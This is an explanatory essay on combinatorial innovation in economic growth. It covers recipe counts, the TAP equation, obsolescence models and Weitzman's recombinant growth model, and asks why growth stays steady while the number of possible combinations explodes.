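# Why innovation grows steadily although the number of possible combinations explodes

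## The puzzle: possible combinations and actual inventions

Most new technologies combine older ones in new ways. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2022) that Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metalworking and a wine press, and that today's machines for printing circuits onto computer chips combine parts from 5,000 suppliers. Programmers build applications from libraries that other programmers wrote, and chemists look for drugs by varying and recombining known structures. Songyuan Teng, an economist at Yale, cites software and drugs as present-day examples of Joseph Schumpeter's idea that economies develop through "new combinations". Economists now call this combinatorial or recombinant innovation.

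The number of possible combinations of technologies grows enormously faster than the number of technologies. If inventions had kept pace with the possible combinations, living standards would have exploded long ago. Instead, output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for a century and a half. So something keeps realized innovation, meaning the inventions people make and use or the productivity gains they bring, from growing as fast as the possible combinations. Economists have proposed several such limiting factors.

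### Counting the recipes

An ingredient here is any existing idea or component, and a recipe is a combination of ingredients. Each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, so N ingredients make 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^N recipes. (This includes the empty recipe and those with a single ingredient, which hardly matter when N is large.) Ten ingredients make 1,024 recipes and twenty make 1,048,576. With 266 ingredients, far fewer than the number of different parts in an ordinary hardware shop, the count reaches roughly 10^80, the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

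This count leaves out many possibilities because it ignores amounts and order. The economist Paul Romer, who brought the argument into modern growth theory in the early 1990s, adds amounts in Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*. He picks four different elements from the hundred or so in the periodic table and mixes them in whole-number proportions between 1 and 10, with the smallest number always 1. This gives about 330 billion recipes, and testing them all at a thousand a day would take laboratories nearly a million years. Romer's figure is too high because he counts each recipe again for every order in which its four elements can be listed. Without the repeats there are about 14 billion recipes, which would take a little under 40,000 years to test. He also leaves out temperature, pressure and every mixture of five or more elements.

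The order of steps matters in, for example, a manufacturing process. Twenty steps can be arranged in about 2 × 10^18 sequences. Jones (2004) calculates in *Growth and Ideas* that someone who had tried one sequence every second since the universe began would have tried less than a fifth of them.

So far N has been fixed, but inventions become ingredients for further inventions, so N grows. Bronze, Romer's example in an interview with PBS, started as a mixture of metals that was worth more than the metals apart, and then became a material for other things. Adding one ingredient doubles the number of recipes, because every old recipe can now be made with or without it. The twenty-first ingredient therefore adds as many recipes as the first twenty made altogether. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) compares this process to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing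 the ones it has, and builds a growth model on it in which the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones is scarce.

This feedback makes the number of recipes grow extremely quickly. Suppose that one recipe in 100,000 is useful and that every useful recipe becomes an ingredient. Twenty ingredients form about a million recipes, which yield about 10 inventions. The next round therefore starts with 30 ingredients, which form more than a billion recipes and yield over 10,000 inventions. In the round after that, the number of recipes has more than 3,000 digits.

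### Four kinds of growth

The word "fast" is too vague to compare such a process with an economy. The table below shows four quantities over five steps, each starting at 2.

| Kind of growth | Rule | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | add 2 each step | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Exponential | double each step | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Faster than exponential | square each step | 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 4.3 billion |
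| Finite-time (blow-up) | growth rate proportional to size | 2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5 | 10 | infinite |

Linear growth adds the same amount each time, so its percentage rate keeps falling. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate. In faster-than-exponential growth, the percentage rate itself rises, but the quantity remains finite at every date. In the extreme case, blow-up, the quantity becomes effectively infinite at a particular date. The blow-up row is the slowest of the four for the first three steps. For most of its course, the coming blow-up is visible only in its growth rate, which climbs from 25% over the first step to 100% over the fourth.

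The two middle rows are also counts of recipes. If N goes up by one each step, 2^N doubles each step, which is exponential growth. If N doubles, 2^N is squared. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) note more generally in *Finding Needles in Haystacks* that when knowledge grows exponentially, the number of potential combinations grows double exponentially. Blow-up occurs once a fixed share of all possible recipes comes into use each period and is immediately added to N.

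### The steady record

Measured growth at the technological frontier belongs in the second row, but with a much smaller rate. *The Facts of Economic Growth* puts US output per person at around $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, a nearly 17-fold rise at an average of about 2% a year. At that rate, income doubles roughly every 36 years. Steady growth is a straight line on a proportional scale, where equal distances represent equal percentage changes. The chart in Conversable Economist's *The Remarkable Steadiness of US Economic Growth* (2023) shows that the American economy moves only a little above and below such a line.

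The straightness of that line is odd given how much was invented along the way. In 1870 there was no electric light in ordinary homes, and no cars, aircraft, antibiotics, transistors or internet. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), a desktop computer now holds 100 million times more transistors than people had to work with in the 1970s. Yet Jones writes that none of these technologies seems to have changed the long-run growth rate, in a passage quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In his slides for the same essay, he raises a gloomier reading, that the great inventions may be what kept growth from slowing down. We cannot tell from the 2% line alone which reading is right, since nobody has observed the twentieth century without electricity.

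Growth has been only roughly steady. The average rate depends on the starting year. Nintil, a research blog, computes 1.95% a year from 1870 but 1.76% from 1800, and growth before 1800 was slower still. Growth varies more over shorter periods. Syverson (2026) reports that output per hour worked, a closer measure of productivity than output per person, grew by only about 1.5% a year through the 2010s. Fortune (2026) gives 1.6% for 2023 and 2.3% for 2024.

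The largest doubt is whether the line measures technology, since output per person also rises when workers get more machines. Economists who want to isolate technology use total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not account for. That series is much less steady. Agrawal and colleagues cite the economic historian Robert Gordon's estimates for the United States: 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57% from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014. A constant rate is therefore a fair description of income growth over many decades, but it overstates how steadily technology has advanced. Gordon's figures don't show an explosion either, because the growth rate has mostly fallen while the stock of ingredients has kept growing.

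### The number of inventions and what each one adds

The recipe count is the number of possible inventions, while the 2% line shows growth in output per hour worked or per person, so the difference between them is not in itself a contradiction. Actual innovation can likewise be measured by the number of inventions or by the productivity they add, and the two can grow at very different rates.

Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2% a year. If each invention raises productivity by 0.01%, 200 inventions are enough every year. If each invention instead adds a fixed 0.01 points, the economy needs 200 inventions in the first year, about 400 a year after 35 years and about 1,450 a year after a century. In this second case, the yearly number of inventions has to grow exponentially to keep productivity growing at 2%, because 0.01 points becomes a smaller percentage gain as productivity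 rises.

Jones calls proportional ideas "large" and the others "small". If ideas are large, he points out, 40,000 valuable discoveries in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985 could support constant exponential growth. If they are small, the number of discoveries per year must keep rising. A surge in new inventions therefore does not show that technology is speeding up, and productivity can grow steadily even when the number of inventions is changing.

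Many inventions are small. In his Econlib essay, Romer describes how coffee shops came to use one lid size for small, medium and large cups, which saves a little storage space and time. He thinks it takes millions of such discoveries to double a nation's average income.

### Five candidates and one question

Separating number from productivity makes the gap between the recipe count and the growth record less paradoxical, but it does not explain why growth came out near 2% rather than near zero or infinity. Five limiting factors come up again and again in the literature:

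1. The hit rate, the share of tested combinations that turn out to be useful, may be very low.
2. Testing cost, the labour, money and time needed to find out whether one combination works, may keep most recipes untried.
3. Fishing out may set in: people find the best or easiest ideas first, and later improvements take more searching.
4. Obsolescence removes technologies from use, and so from the stock available for combination.
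5. The number of researchers is limited and cannot grow at anything like the speed of 2^N.

The first objection that occurs to most people is that few of the possible combinations are useful. The economist George Akerlof supposedly raised it at one of the early seminars where Romer presented his calculations. He granted that the number of combinations was huge, but asked, "aren't most of them like chicken ice cream!" Jones tells the story as hearsay, and the wording differs slightly in his 2004 survey. Romer's argument allows for many useless combinations, because a tiny fraction of an astronomical number can still be a very large number. In the 1993 passage that Agrawal and colleagues place at the head of their chapter, he asks the reader to consider that only an extremely small fraction of the possible mixtures may be valuable, and he still calls the size of the search space a blessing.

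The time it takes to test each combination is a separate problem from how few combinations work, although the two are often mentioned together. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* retells Weitzman's example of Thomas Edison, who tried thousands of materials as the filament of his light bulb before one worked. He needed thousands of trials because so few materials worked. Each trial also took hours in a workshop, which would have slowed him down even if one material in ten had worked.

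Each factor may either delay an explosion or change the kind of growth. A low but constant hit rate only delays it. In the earlier example, one recipe in 100,000 was useful. If only one in a billion is useful, 20 ingredients yield nothing, but 34 yield about 17 inventions. Adding these to the ingredients gives 51, which yield more than two million inventions. Starting with 14 more ingredients therefore makes up for a ten-thousandfold drop in the hit rate.

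If the hit rate instead stays at its original value but the world's laboratories can test only a thousand recipes a day, they will find about one useful recipe every hundred days, however many are waiting. This limit changes the kind of growth. The total number of inventions grows linearly, as in the first row of the table, and no longer depends on the size of 2^N. If the number of tests grew by 2% a year, the yearly number of inventions would also grow by 2% a year.

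Delay is the harder of the two to reconcile with the US record. If some factor had only postponed the explosion, the growth rate would still rise, as in the bottom row of the table, but the US rate has not risen over a period in which income per person grew about seventeenfold. Delay could still be right if the number of inventions is accelerating while each one adds less. Growth would then be steady because of the shrinking contribution of each invention, which is a second limiting factor, rather than because of the low hit rate.

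## Equations of combinatorial growth: low hit rates and obsolescence

The best-known equation for inventions that become ingredients for further inventions comes from the Theory of the Adjacent Possible, or TAP. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that can come into being in one step from what already exists. Bronze enters the adjacent possible once people have copper, tin and a hot enough fire, but a bronze bell enters it only after they have made bronze. Roger Koppl, Kauffman and two co-authors put the idea into an equation in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018) and used it to explain the Industrial Revolution.

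Later versions of the equation include two of the five limiting factors, the hit rate and obsolescence, as adjustable parameters. Varying these parameters shows whether either factor can turn explosive growth into steady growth or only delays the explosion.

### The TAP equation term by term

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2023), in *The TAP equation*, write it as follows:

M(t+1) = (1 − μ) · M(t) + Σ α_i · C(M(t), i), where i runs from 2 to M(t)

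M(t) is the number of different things that exist at step t. The loss rate μ (mu) is the share of them that drops out of use at each step, so (1 − μ) · M(t) things survive. C(M, i) is the number of ways to pick i things out of M. For example, four things make six pairs, four groups of three and one group of four. The success rate α_i (alpha) is the fraction of combinations of i things that yield something new at each step. It is similar to the hit rate, but the hit rate covers only combinations that somebody has tested. The TAP equation has no term for testing, so α_i reflects both whether anyone tries a combination and whether it works.

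In the simplest case, α is the same for combinations of every size. M things can form 2^M − M − 1 combinations of two or more, which is the 2^M possible recipes minus the empty one and the M single-ingredient ones. A fraction α of these combinations comes into being at each step.

If α is 1 and μ is 0, every combination works and nothing disappears. Two things, A and B, then make one combination, AB, which brings the stock to 3. Three things make three pairs and one group of three, so the next stock is 7. Seven things make 120 combinations, which brings the stock to 127. The fourth step gives about 10^38 things, and the number after that has more than 10^37 digits.

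Some of these things are duplicates, because the equation pairs A with B again at every step even though AB already exists. Cortês and colleagues also calculate the sequence without duplicates, and it grows almost as explosively: 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17.

All of these numbers are finite. The stock becomes infinite only if the time steps shrink until time is continuous. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the date at which this happens, but warn that real systems are discrete and finite and so never reach infinity. The difference matters little here, since 10^38 inventions are as impossible as infinitely many. Cortês and colleagues record a blow-up in their simulations when the stock passes ten billion.

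### Why a low hit rate only delays the explosion

If the process starts with two things, cutting α from 1 to 0.01 delays the blow-up from step 5 to step 85, and cutting it to 0.0001 delays it to about step 7,800. Once α is small, the wait is roughly inversely proportional to it. The curve keeps its shape, a long plateau followed by a nearly vertical rise.

The explosion still happens because, as in the recipe count, each new thing at least doubles the number of options. With α = 0.01 and a stock of 2, there is only one combination to make, so the first new thing takes about 100 steps. The next takes at most 50 steps, the one after that at most 25, and so on. However many things are added, the total never exceeds 200 steps. The actual figure of 85 is lower because the number of combinations more than doubles at first, from 1 to 4 to 11, and because the equation also counts fractions of things.

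A uniform success rate is not very realistic, since combining many things is presumably harder than combining two. Cortês and colleagues also try a version in which each additional ingredient divides the success rate by a factor a, so that α_i = α / a^(i−1). With α = 1 and a = 100, one pair in a hundred succeeds, one group of three in ten thousand and one group of four in a million. The table gives their blow-up times without losses. In rows with a = 1, the success rate is the same for groups of every size.

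| Starting stock | α | a | Step of blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 85 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 1 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 144 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,392 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,000 | 216 |
| 100 | 1 | 10,000 | 206 |

Making larger combinations harder again only lengthens the wait, roughly in proportion to a. The wait also depends heavily on the starting stock. With α = 0.0001, starting from ten things instead of two cuts it from 7,800 steps to 20.

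When a is much larger than the stock, nearly all successful combinations are pairs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the stock, far more slowly than 2^M but still fast enough for a blow-up. The stock grows by a fraction of about α(M − 1)/(2a) per step, so doubling the stock roughly doubles its percentage growth rate. The American growth rate has not risen in this way, so this version too fits the record only if each new technology has added less and less.

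Feedback weaker than pairing also leads to an explosion. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) begins with a model in which the number of new inventions per year is proportional to N^(1+z), where N is the number of existing inventions. Growth is exponential if z is 0, but N becomes infinite at a finite date if z is even slightly higher.

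This is why economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" case, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes. The case is a little less narrow than the phrase suggests, because growth proportional to N log N is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Growth proportional to e^N, which is essentially the TAP equation in continuous time, does reach infinity in finite time, though it lags behind the milder explosive curves until just before then.

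A uniform hit rate α would also have to be absurdly low. A thousand things can form about 10^301 combinations, so α would have to be below 10^−301 for fewer than one new thing to appear per step. Ten more things would multiply the number of combinations by about a thousand, and α would have to fall again. A hit rate can stop the explosion only if it keeps falling as the stock grows, about as fast as the number of combinations rises, and one then has to explain why it falls.

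### Obsolescence at a fixed rate

Obsolescence looks more promising, since it removes ingredients as well as inventions. The stock stays constant if the losses, μM, equal the gains, α(2^M − M − 1). Dividing both by M gives the critical loss rate:

critical μ = α(2^M − M − 1) / M

For α = 0.01 and a stock of 2, the threshold dropout rate is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. If items drop out faster than that, the stock shrinks, fewer combinations are possible, and eventually nothing is left. If they drop out more slowly, the stock grows, gains increase faster than losses, and the stock eventually blows up.

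Almost every loss rate leads to either a blow-up or extinction. Cortês and colleagues find that the blow-up comes at step 85 without losses, at step 167 with a loss rate of 0.004, at 327 with 0.0049, at 504 with 0.00499 and at 686 with 0.004999. Bringing the loss rate ten times closer to the critical value delays the blow-up by only another 160 to 180 steps. With a loss rate of 0.01, everything dies out.

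A loss rate exactly at the critical value would not produce steady growth either, because the stock would stay constant and the slightest disturbance would start it growing or shrinking. For losses to hold growth down permanently, the loss rate would have to rise with the stock. With α = 0.01, the critical rate is 0.5% per step for two things, about 5% for five and 31% for eight. For ten things it is slightly above 100%, so the number of things would grow even if people scrapped the entire old stock at every step.

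Adding chance to the model still does not produce steady growth. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, criticise the original 2018 equation because it produces fractional numbers of things, leaves out chance and does not let things disappear. In their version, each combination has a small probability of producing one new thing in any short interval, and each existing thing has a small probability of disappearing, so the total rises or falls by one at a time.

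Steel and colleagues prove that without losses this process explodes in finite time with probability 1. In their example, the stock starts at ten things, and a combination of i things succeeds at a rate of 0.01^i. The average time to the explosion is 241.73, with a standard deviation of 12.26. With losses, they prove that the process either explodes or dies out, again with probability 1. When they ran the example ten times with a loss rate of 0.01, seven runs exploded and three died out. Either outcome was possible until a run had about 100 things, after which it soon exploded.

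The probability of dying out falls quickly as the loss rate μ decreases. Steel and colleagues show that, in this example, it is at most (μ/0.01)^10 when μ is below 0.01. At a loss rate of 0.005, it is therefore below one in a thousand.

### Ageing that speeds up with invention

Some models of obsolescence prevent the blow-up. Solé and colleagues number inventions in order of appearance, and each invention counts for less in new combinations as more inventions follow it.

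In one version, this weight falls as a power of the number of newer inventions, with an exponent γ (gamma). If γ is 0.5, an invention with 100 successors counts a tenth as much as one with a single successor. When each new invention combines k older ones, the number of new inventions per year is proportional to N^(k(1−γ)). Growth blows up whenever k(1−γ) is greater than 1, which for pairs means any γ below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, growth is exponential, and above 0.5 the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Ageing of this kind changes the condition for exponential growth, but the condition must still be met exactly.

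In the other version, the weight falls exponentially, and there is no blow-up for any k. The weights of all past inventions, however many there are, never add up to more than 1/γ. Solé and colleagues use a γ of two millionths in their main example, so the usable stock of inventions is never equivalent to more than 500,000 new ones. While the total is far below that ceiling, growth appears to be heading for a blow-up. Near the ceiling, the number of usable combinations stops rising, and the number of inventions per year becomes constant. The "black hole" of the title is the growing mass of inventions that nobody combines any more.

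The decisive assumption in the model by Solé and colleagues is that an invention ages with the number of newer inventions rather than with the years that pass. If inventors work ten times faster, old inventions become useless ten times sooner. In the TAP equation, by contrast, things drop out at a fixed rate per step no matter how much people invent, and once the stock is large enough, new inventions exceed the losses at any such rate. If Solé and colleagues had let inventions age exponentially in years, their model would in effect have had the TAP loss rate, and the blow-up would have been possible again.

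Ageing by displacement makes sense for products that replace one another, as cars replaced carriages, but less sense for wheels and screws, which engineers still combine with the newest components. Patent records give some evidence on which case is more common.

Even if this ageing is realistic, the number of inventions in the model grows linearly. That fits the record of steady growth only if each idea raises productivity by a fixed percentage, which makes it "large" in Jones's sense.

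### Steady growth before a blow-up

Most versions of the TAP equation produce a flat plateau and then an explosion, which looks nothing like a century and a half of growth at 2%. Cortês and colleagues also study a "two-scale" variant that resembles this steady growth much more closely. It includes new things made by modifying a single existing one, such as a toy redesigned only to fix a flaw in the previous model. These modifications happen at a rate α_1, far more often than successful combinations.

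In their example, α_1 is 0.01, the success rate for combinations is one in a million, and nothing drops out of use. At first, combinations contribute almost nothing, and the stock grows exponentially at 1% per step. Around step 210, when the stock has reached about 17, combinations overtake modifications and the blow-up begins.

Cortês and colleagues write that the exponential phase gives essentially no warning. Calculating the equation from a stock of 2 supports this. The stock grows by 1.01% at step 160 and by about 1.1% at step 194, and fewer than 30 steps later it has passed ten billion. To anticipate the explosion, an economist would have to notice a rise in growth of a tenth of a percentage point, but actual growth often changes by more than that from one year to the next.

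A long record of steady growth is therefore weak evidence that steady growth will last, and no evidence that an explosion is coming. Solé and colleagues also mix modifications with pairwise combinations, but they add exponential ageing. In their model, growth is exponential at first and comes mostly from modifications. It speeds up when combinations take over, then slows to linear growth if ageing is strong enough. The exponential phase resembles the one in the two-scale variant, but what follows is very different.

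Fitting a blow-up date to past data does not help much. Bellina and colleagues repeat an old example from population growth in which, using data up to their own times, Charlemagne would have predicted an infinite population in 300 years and Napoleon in 30.

Still, the two-scale variant is more useful as a warning about extrapolation than as an account of past growth. Its growth is steady only while combinations contribute almost nothing. Applied to the American record, this implies that modifications of single things produced nearly all the growth since 1870. That is hard to believe, because the period produced cars, aircraft and computers, all of which combine many older technologies.

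### A pool of ideas that grows exponentially

A combinatorial model can grow exponentially without end. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, wanted to explain why the performance of many technologies improves exponentially, at rates between 3% and 65% a year. Their simulation contains a pool of ideas about how to make something work, such as sending light down a fibre by reflecting it off the inner walls. At each step the program tries to combine pairs of ideas, and each attempt has a 0.25 probability of producing a new one. Starting with ten ideas, the pool grew exponentially at a rate of 0.116 per step, close to the 0.118 given by their formula, ln(1 + 0.25/2).

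The growth stays exponential because the number of attempts is capped. At each step the program makes half as many attempts as there are ideas, so each idea takes part in one attempt on average. With ten ideas, it tries five of the 45 possible pairs, and with a thousand, it tries 500 of almost 500,000. The share of pairs tried falls from one in 9 to one in 999, which exactly offsets the faster growth in the number of pairs. If the program tried a fixed share of all pairs, the pool of ideas would grow faster than exponentially.

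Basnet and Magee give no economic reason for the cap. They say only that they want each idea to combine once per step on average, and they built the model to match exponential trends in the data. The simulation therefore shows that growth is exponential if the number of attempts keeps pace with the number of ideas, but it doesn't explain who makes the additional attempts.

They also test whether the pool could run out of combinations. In the basic simulation, an idea can combine with its own descendants repeatedly, which they consider unrealistic. If each derived idea may use a basic idea only once, n basic ideas allow at most 2^n − 1 ideas in total. With ten basic ideas, the pool stops growing at 1,023 ideas until science supplies another basic idea. In runs that started with five basic ideas and added new ones slowly, the pool stalled repeatedly, and its growth rate fell to 0.055 or 0.039.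 With 20 basic ideas at the start, or a fast supply from science, the rate stayed close to 0.118, because each new basic idea roughly doubles the maximum number of ideas.

Under the same restriction, the TAP example that ran 3, 7, 127 would have stopped at three things: A, B and AB. The restriction is too strict for much of technology, since a computer chip repeats the same kind of transistor billions of times. But it shows that the TAP explosion depends heavily on counting repeated use of the same ingredients as something new.

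Bellina and colleagues derive exponential growth differently. American patents carry codes for the technologies they use, and the number of distinct codes rose roughly linearly until 1980. In their model patents are combinations of codes, so the number of patents grows exponentially with the number of codes and therefore also over time. The TAP equation explodes only if new combinations become ingredients for further ones, and this model avoids that because new patents do not create new codes.

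### The missing inventors

The most serious objection to the TAP equation is that it leaves out the people who have to try the combinations. A fixed fraction of all combinations succeeds at every step, as if every one had been tried. In the worked example, the stock of 127 things forms about 1.7 × 10^38 combinations, and the equation turns them all into new things in a single step. Eight billion people, each testing one combination per second, would need around 7 × 10^20 years to test them all.

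Cortês and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest a "logistic" version of the equation. In population biology, a logistic model slows the growth of a species as its members compete for resources. Here, the number of inventors would limit how many inventions people can generate and test. They leave the question of whether such a term would curb the later stages of the explosion for future work.

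Andrecut (2023), in *Reaction Diffusion TAP*, objects that the original equation assumes unlimited resources for innovation. He adds a stock of resources, such as human capital and energy, that regrows by itself and that innovation uses up. The outcome depends on how fast the resources regrow. In his simulations, a regrowth rate of 0.2 gives a long slow phase and then a sudden rise. At 0.1 the number of things rises and falls in lasting cycles, because each burst of innovation exhausts the resources, which then have to recover before the next. At 0.075 innovation collapses after a short burst.

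None of these three outcomes is steady exponential growth, partly because Andrecut also assumes a fixed maximum for the number of things and for the resources, which rules out lasting growth. He treats people and energy as a single quantity and sets its regrowth rate from outside the model. We therefore cannot use his equations to work out how many people a society would put to work on research, or how much effort they would need to test one combination.

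## Models in which testing takes labour and money

Weitzman's 1998 model connects the testing of combinations to the economy's output, which the TAP equation does not. In the model, people have to spend money on a combination before they know whether it works. The money comes out of the economy's output, which grows as useful ideas accumulate. Growth speeds up while untested combinations are scarce and settles at a constant percentage rate once they are plentiful.

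### From scarce combinations to scarce money

In the simplest case a combination is a pair, so A ideas can form A(A − 1)/2 combinations. Each pair counts only in the period when it first becomes possible, which removes the duplicates that inflate the TAP numbers. Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, restates the rule for new ideas as follows:

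A(t+1) − A(t) = π · H(t)

H(t) is the number of new pairs in period t, and π is the probability that a pair yields a useful idea. If π is constant, growth can keep speeding up, as in the TAP equation.

In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, the economist Matt Clancy gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. He assumes that 1% of all pairs are useful, so these yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 11,026 pairs, but people have already tested 4,950 of them, so 6,076 are new. The table continues the calculation and adds the cost of testing every new pair, using Clancy's figure of $1 million per pair.

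| Period | Ideas at the start | New pairs | Useful ideas found | Cost of testing every new pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 | $5 billion |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 | $6 billion |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 | $11 billion |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 | $28 billion |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 | $128 billion |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 | $1.6 trillion |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million | $153 trillion |

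The table drops fractions at every step. Clancy rounds the second batch of ideas up to 61, but one gets his later totals of 1.6 million and 153 million pairs only by rounding down throughout.

The United States produced $21 trillion of output in 2020, enough to pay for 21 million tests. If Americans had spent all of it on research, they could have tested every new pair through period 5, and even period 5 would have taken less than a tenth of their output. In period 6 they could have tested only about one pair in seven, which would have given them 210,000 new ideas instead of 1.5 million. In period 7 there would have been about 26 billion new pairs, and the same budget would have covered fewer than one in a thousand.

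No economy spends all its output on research, but a smaller budget only makes the switch happen earlier. With 3% of output, enough for 630,000 tests, money would already have run short in period 5.

This switch could explain why growth was slow for most of history, then accelerated, and has been steady since. Clancy notes that Weitzman remarks in passing on how well a long slow phase followed by an explosion fits the history of innovation. But the timing depends heavily on counting only pairs. About 6,500 ideas are needed to form 21 million pairs, but 25 are enough to form that many combinations if every size counts. People had more than 25 materials and tools long before the Industrial Revolution, so if every size counts, they would have run out of time and money for testing in prehistory, and the switch can't explain why growth took off when it did.

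### Why the number of combinations stops mattering

In Weitzman's model, the probability π that a combination succeeds rises with the amount people spend on it, but each additional dollar helps less than the one before. If people divide a research budget J evenly among H combinations, they get H · π(J/H) useful ideas.

Suppose, for illustration, that spending x million dollars on a combination gives it a probability of x/(x + 100) of working. The table shows the results of dividing a $100 billion research budget among more and more combinations.

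| Combinations | Spending on each | Probability of success | Useful ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10 billion | 99% | 9.9 |
| 100 | $1 billion | 91% | 91 |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | $10 million | 9% | 909 |
| 100,000 | $1 million | 1% | 990 |
| 1,000,000 | $100,000 | 0.1% | 999 |

With ten combinations, almost all of them work and most of the money is wasted. Raising the number to a hundred gives nearly ten times as many useful ideas. At the bottom of the table, a tenfold increase in combinations adds only nine ideas. $100 billion never buys more than 1,000 useful ideas, however many combinations there are, so a useful idea always costs at least $100 million. The cost is also $100 million in Clancy's example, where finding one useful idea takes a hundred tests at $1 million each.

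Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, derive this minimum cost of a useful idea for any function of the same general shape. It equals 1/π′(0), where π′(0) is the probability of success per dollar for the first dollar spent on a combination. As ideas accumulate, the cost falls towards this minimum and then stays there.

The result holds only if π′(0) is finite, which Privileggi lists among his assumptions. If the probability instead rose with the square root of spending, the first dollar would be infinitely productive. Four times as many combinations would yield twice as many useful ideas from the same budget, and the number of combinations would always matter. In practical terms, Weitzman's limit holds only if people learn next to nothing from looking at a combination with less than some minimum effort, so very cheap pre-screening would weaken it.

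### The growth rate

Once the cost of a useful idea is constant, the number of new ones each year is the research budget divided by that cost. Suppose an economy with a yearly output of $21 trillion spends 3% of it, or $630 billion, on research. If a useful idea costs $100 million, that budget produces 6,300 a year. If each idea, together with the buildings and machines that go with it, adds $67 million to yearly output, output rises by about $420 billion, or 2%.

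The next year's research budget is then also 2% larger and buys 2% more ideas. Growth is exponential because the budget grows in proportion to what earlier research has produced. Clancy compares this to a population of animals with plenty of food, in which every animal has the same number of young. The ideas are "small" in Jones's sense, so steady growth requires more of them each year, and a richer economy supplies them by paying for more tests.

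The full model also includes capital, meaning buildings and machines. Output Y depends on capital K and on labour L multiplied by the stock of ideas A, so Y = F(K, A·L). Doubling both K and A doubles output. If people put a share s_K of output into new capital and a share s into research, then each year K grows by s_K·Y and A grows by π′(0)·s·Y. When both grow at the same rate g, K must equal s_K·Y/g and A must equal π′(0)·s·Y/g. Putting these into the function for output and cancelling Y leaves

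g = F(s_K, π′(0)·s·L)

Tsur and Zemel identify this as Weitzman's general formula for the long-run growth rate. It contains the two shares, the cost of a useful idea, and the size of the labour force, but not the number of possible combinations. The explosion in combinations affects long-run growth only by ensuring that people never run out of things to test.

The effect of each quantity on the growth rate depends on the function F. In the common textbook version, where capital has a weight of one third, doubling the research share or halving the cost of an idea raises the growth rate by 59%, while doubling the share that goes into capital raises it by 26%.

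In the formula, doubling the labour force, L, also raises the growth rate by 59%, because twice as many people use each new idea and the larger economy pays for more research. Tsur and Zemel hold the labour force constant, but the American labour force has grown many times over since 1870 without any lasting rise in the growth rate. For the model to fit, something must have offset the effect of this increase, such as a rising cost of ideas.

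### When growth halts or becomes infinite

According to Clancy's summary, Weitzman also finds that growth can halt if combining ideas gets progressively harder and ideas are important enough for progress. If combining gets easier, growth can become infinite.

In the growth formula, as useful ideas become more and more expensive, π′(0) approaches zero and growth approaches F(s_K, 0), the rate an economy could sustain by adding capital alone. In the textbook version that rate is zero, because adding capital without new ideas brings smaller and smaller gains. If capital could replace ideas well enough, growth would continue without research. As ideas become almost free, growth rises without limit unless a shortage of capital holds it back.

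Even a modest change in cost can affect growth. The next table uses a simplified version of the model in which output is proportional to the number of ideas and the research share is constant. Growth starts at 2% a year, and the cost of a useful idea changes by a given percentage each time the stock of ideas doubles.

| Change in cost per doubling of ideas | Growth after 150 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|
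| Falls by 10% | 3.7% | infinite after about 330 years |
| No change | 2% | 2% |
| Rises by 10% | 1.4% | falls towards zero |
| Doubles | 0.5% | falls towards zero |

Exponential growth is therefore a knife-edge case here too. But over the century and a half of the American record, the simplified model gives growth between 1.4% and 3.7% as long as the cost changes by no more than 10% per doubling. Wars, depressions and changes in the research share could hide a slow drift for a long time.

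### Economies that never start

Weitzman takes the shares of output that go into research and capital as given. Tsur and Zemel let a government choose them so that people are as well off as possible over time, and find another way in which growth can stop. Research pays in the long run only if capital and knowledge together earn a higher return than people demand for waiting. If r is that long-run return, ρ the rate at which people discount the future, and σ a measure of how strongly they prefer steady consumption to rising consumption, the growth rate is

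g = (r − ρ)/σ

With a return r of 5%, a discount rate ρ of 1% and a σ of 2, growth is 2%. If r is below ρ, the economy stops growing.

Even an economy that meets this condition may stagnate if it starts with too little capital. When ideas are few, combinations are scarce and each useful idea costs more. People in a poor economy may then stop saving before research becomes worth paying for. Above a threshold of starting capital, people eventually pay for research and growth continues indefinitely. *Takeoff vs. stagnation in endogenous recombinant growth models* (Privileggi, 2015) develops numerical methods for estimating this threshold.

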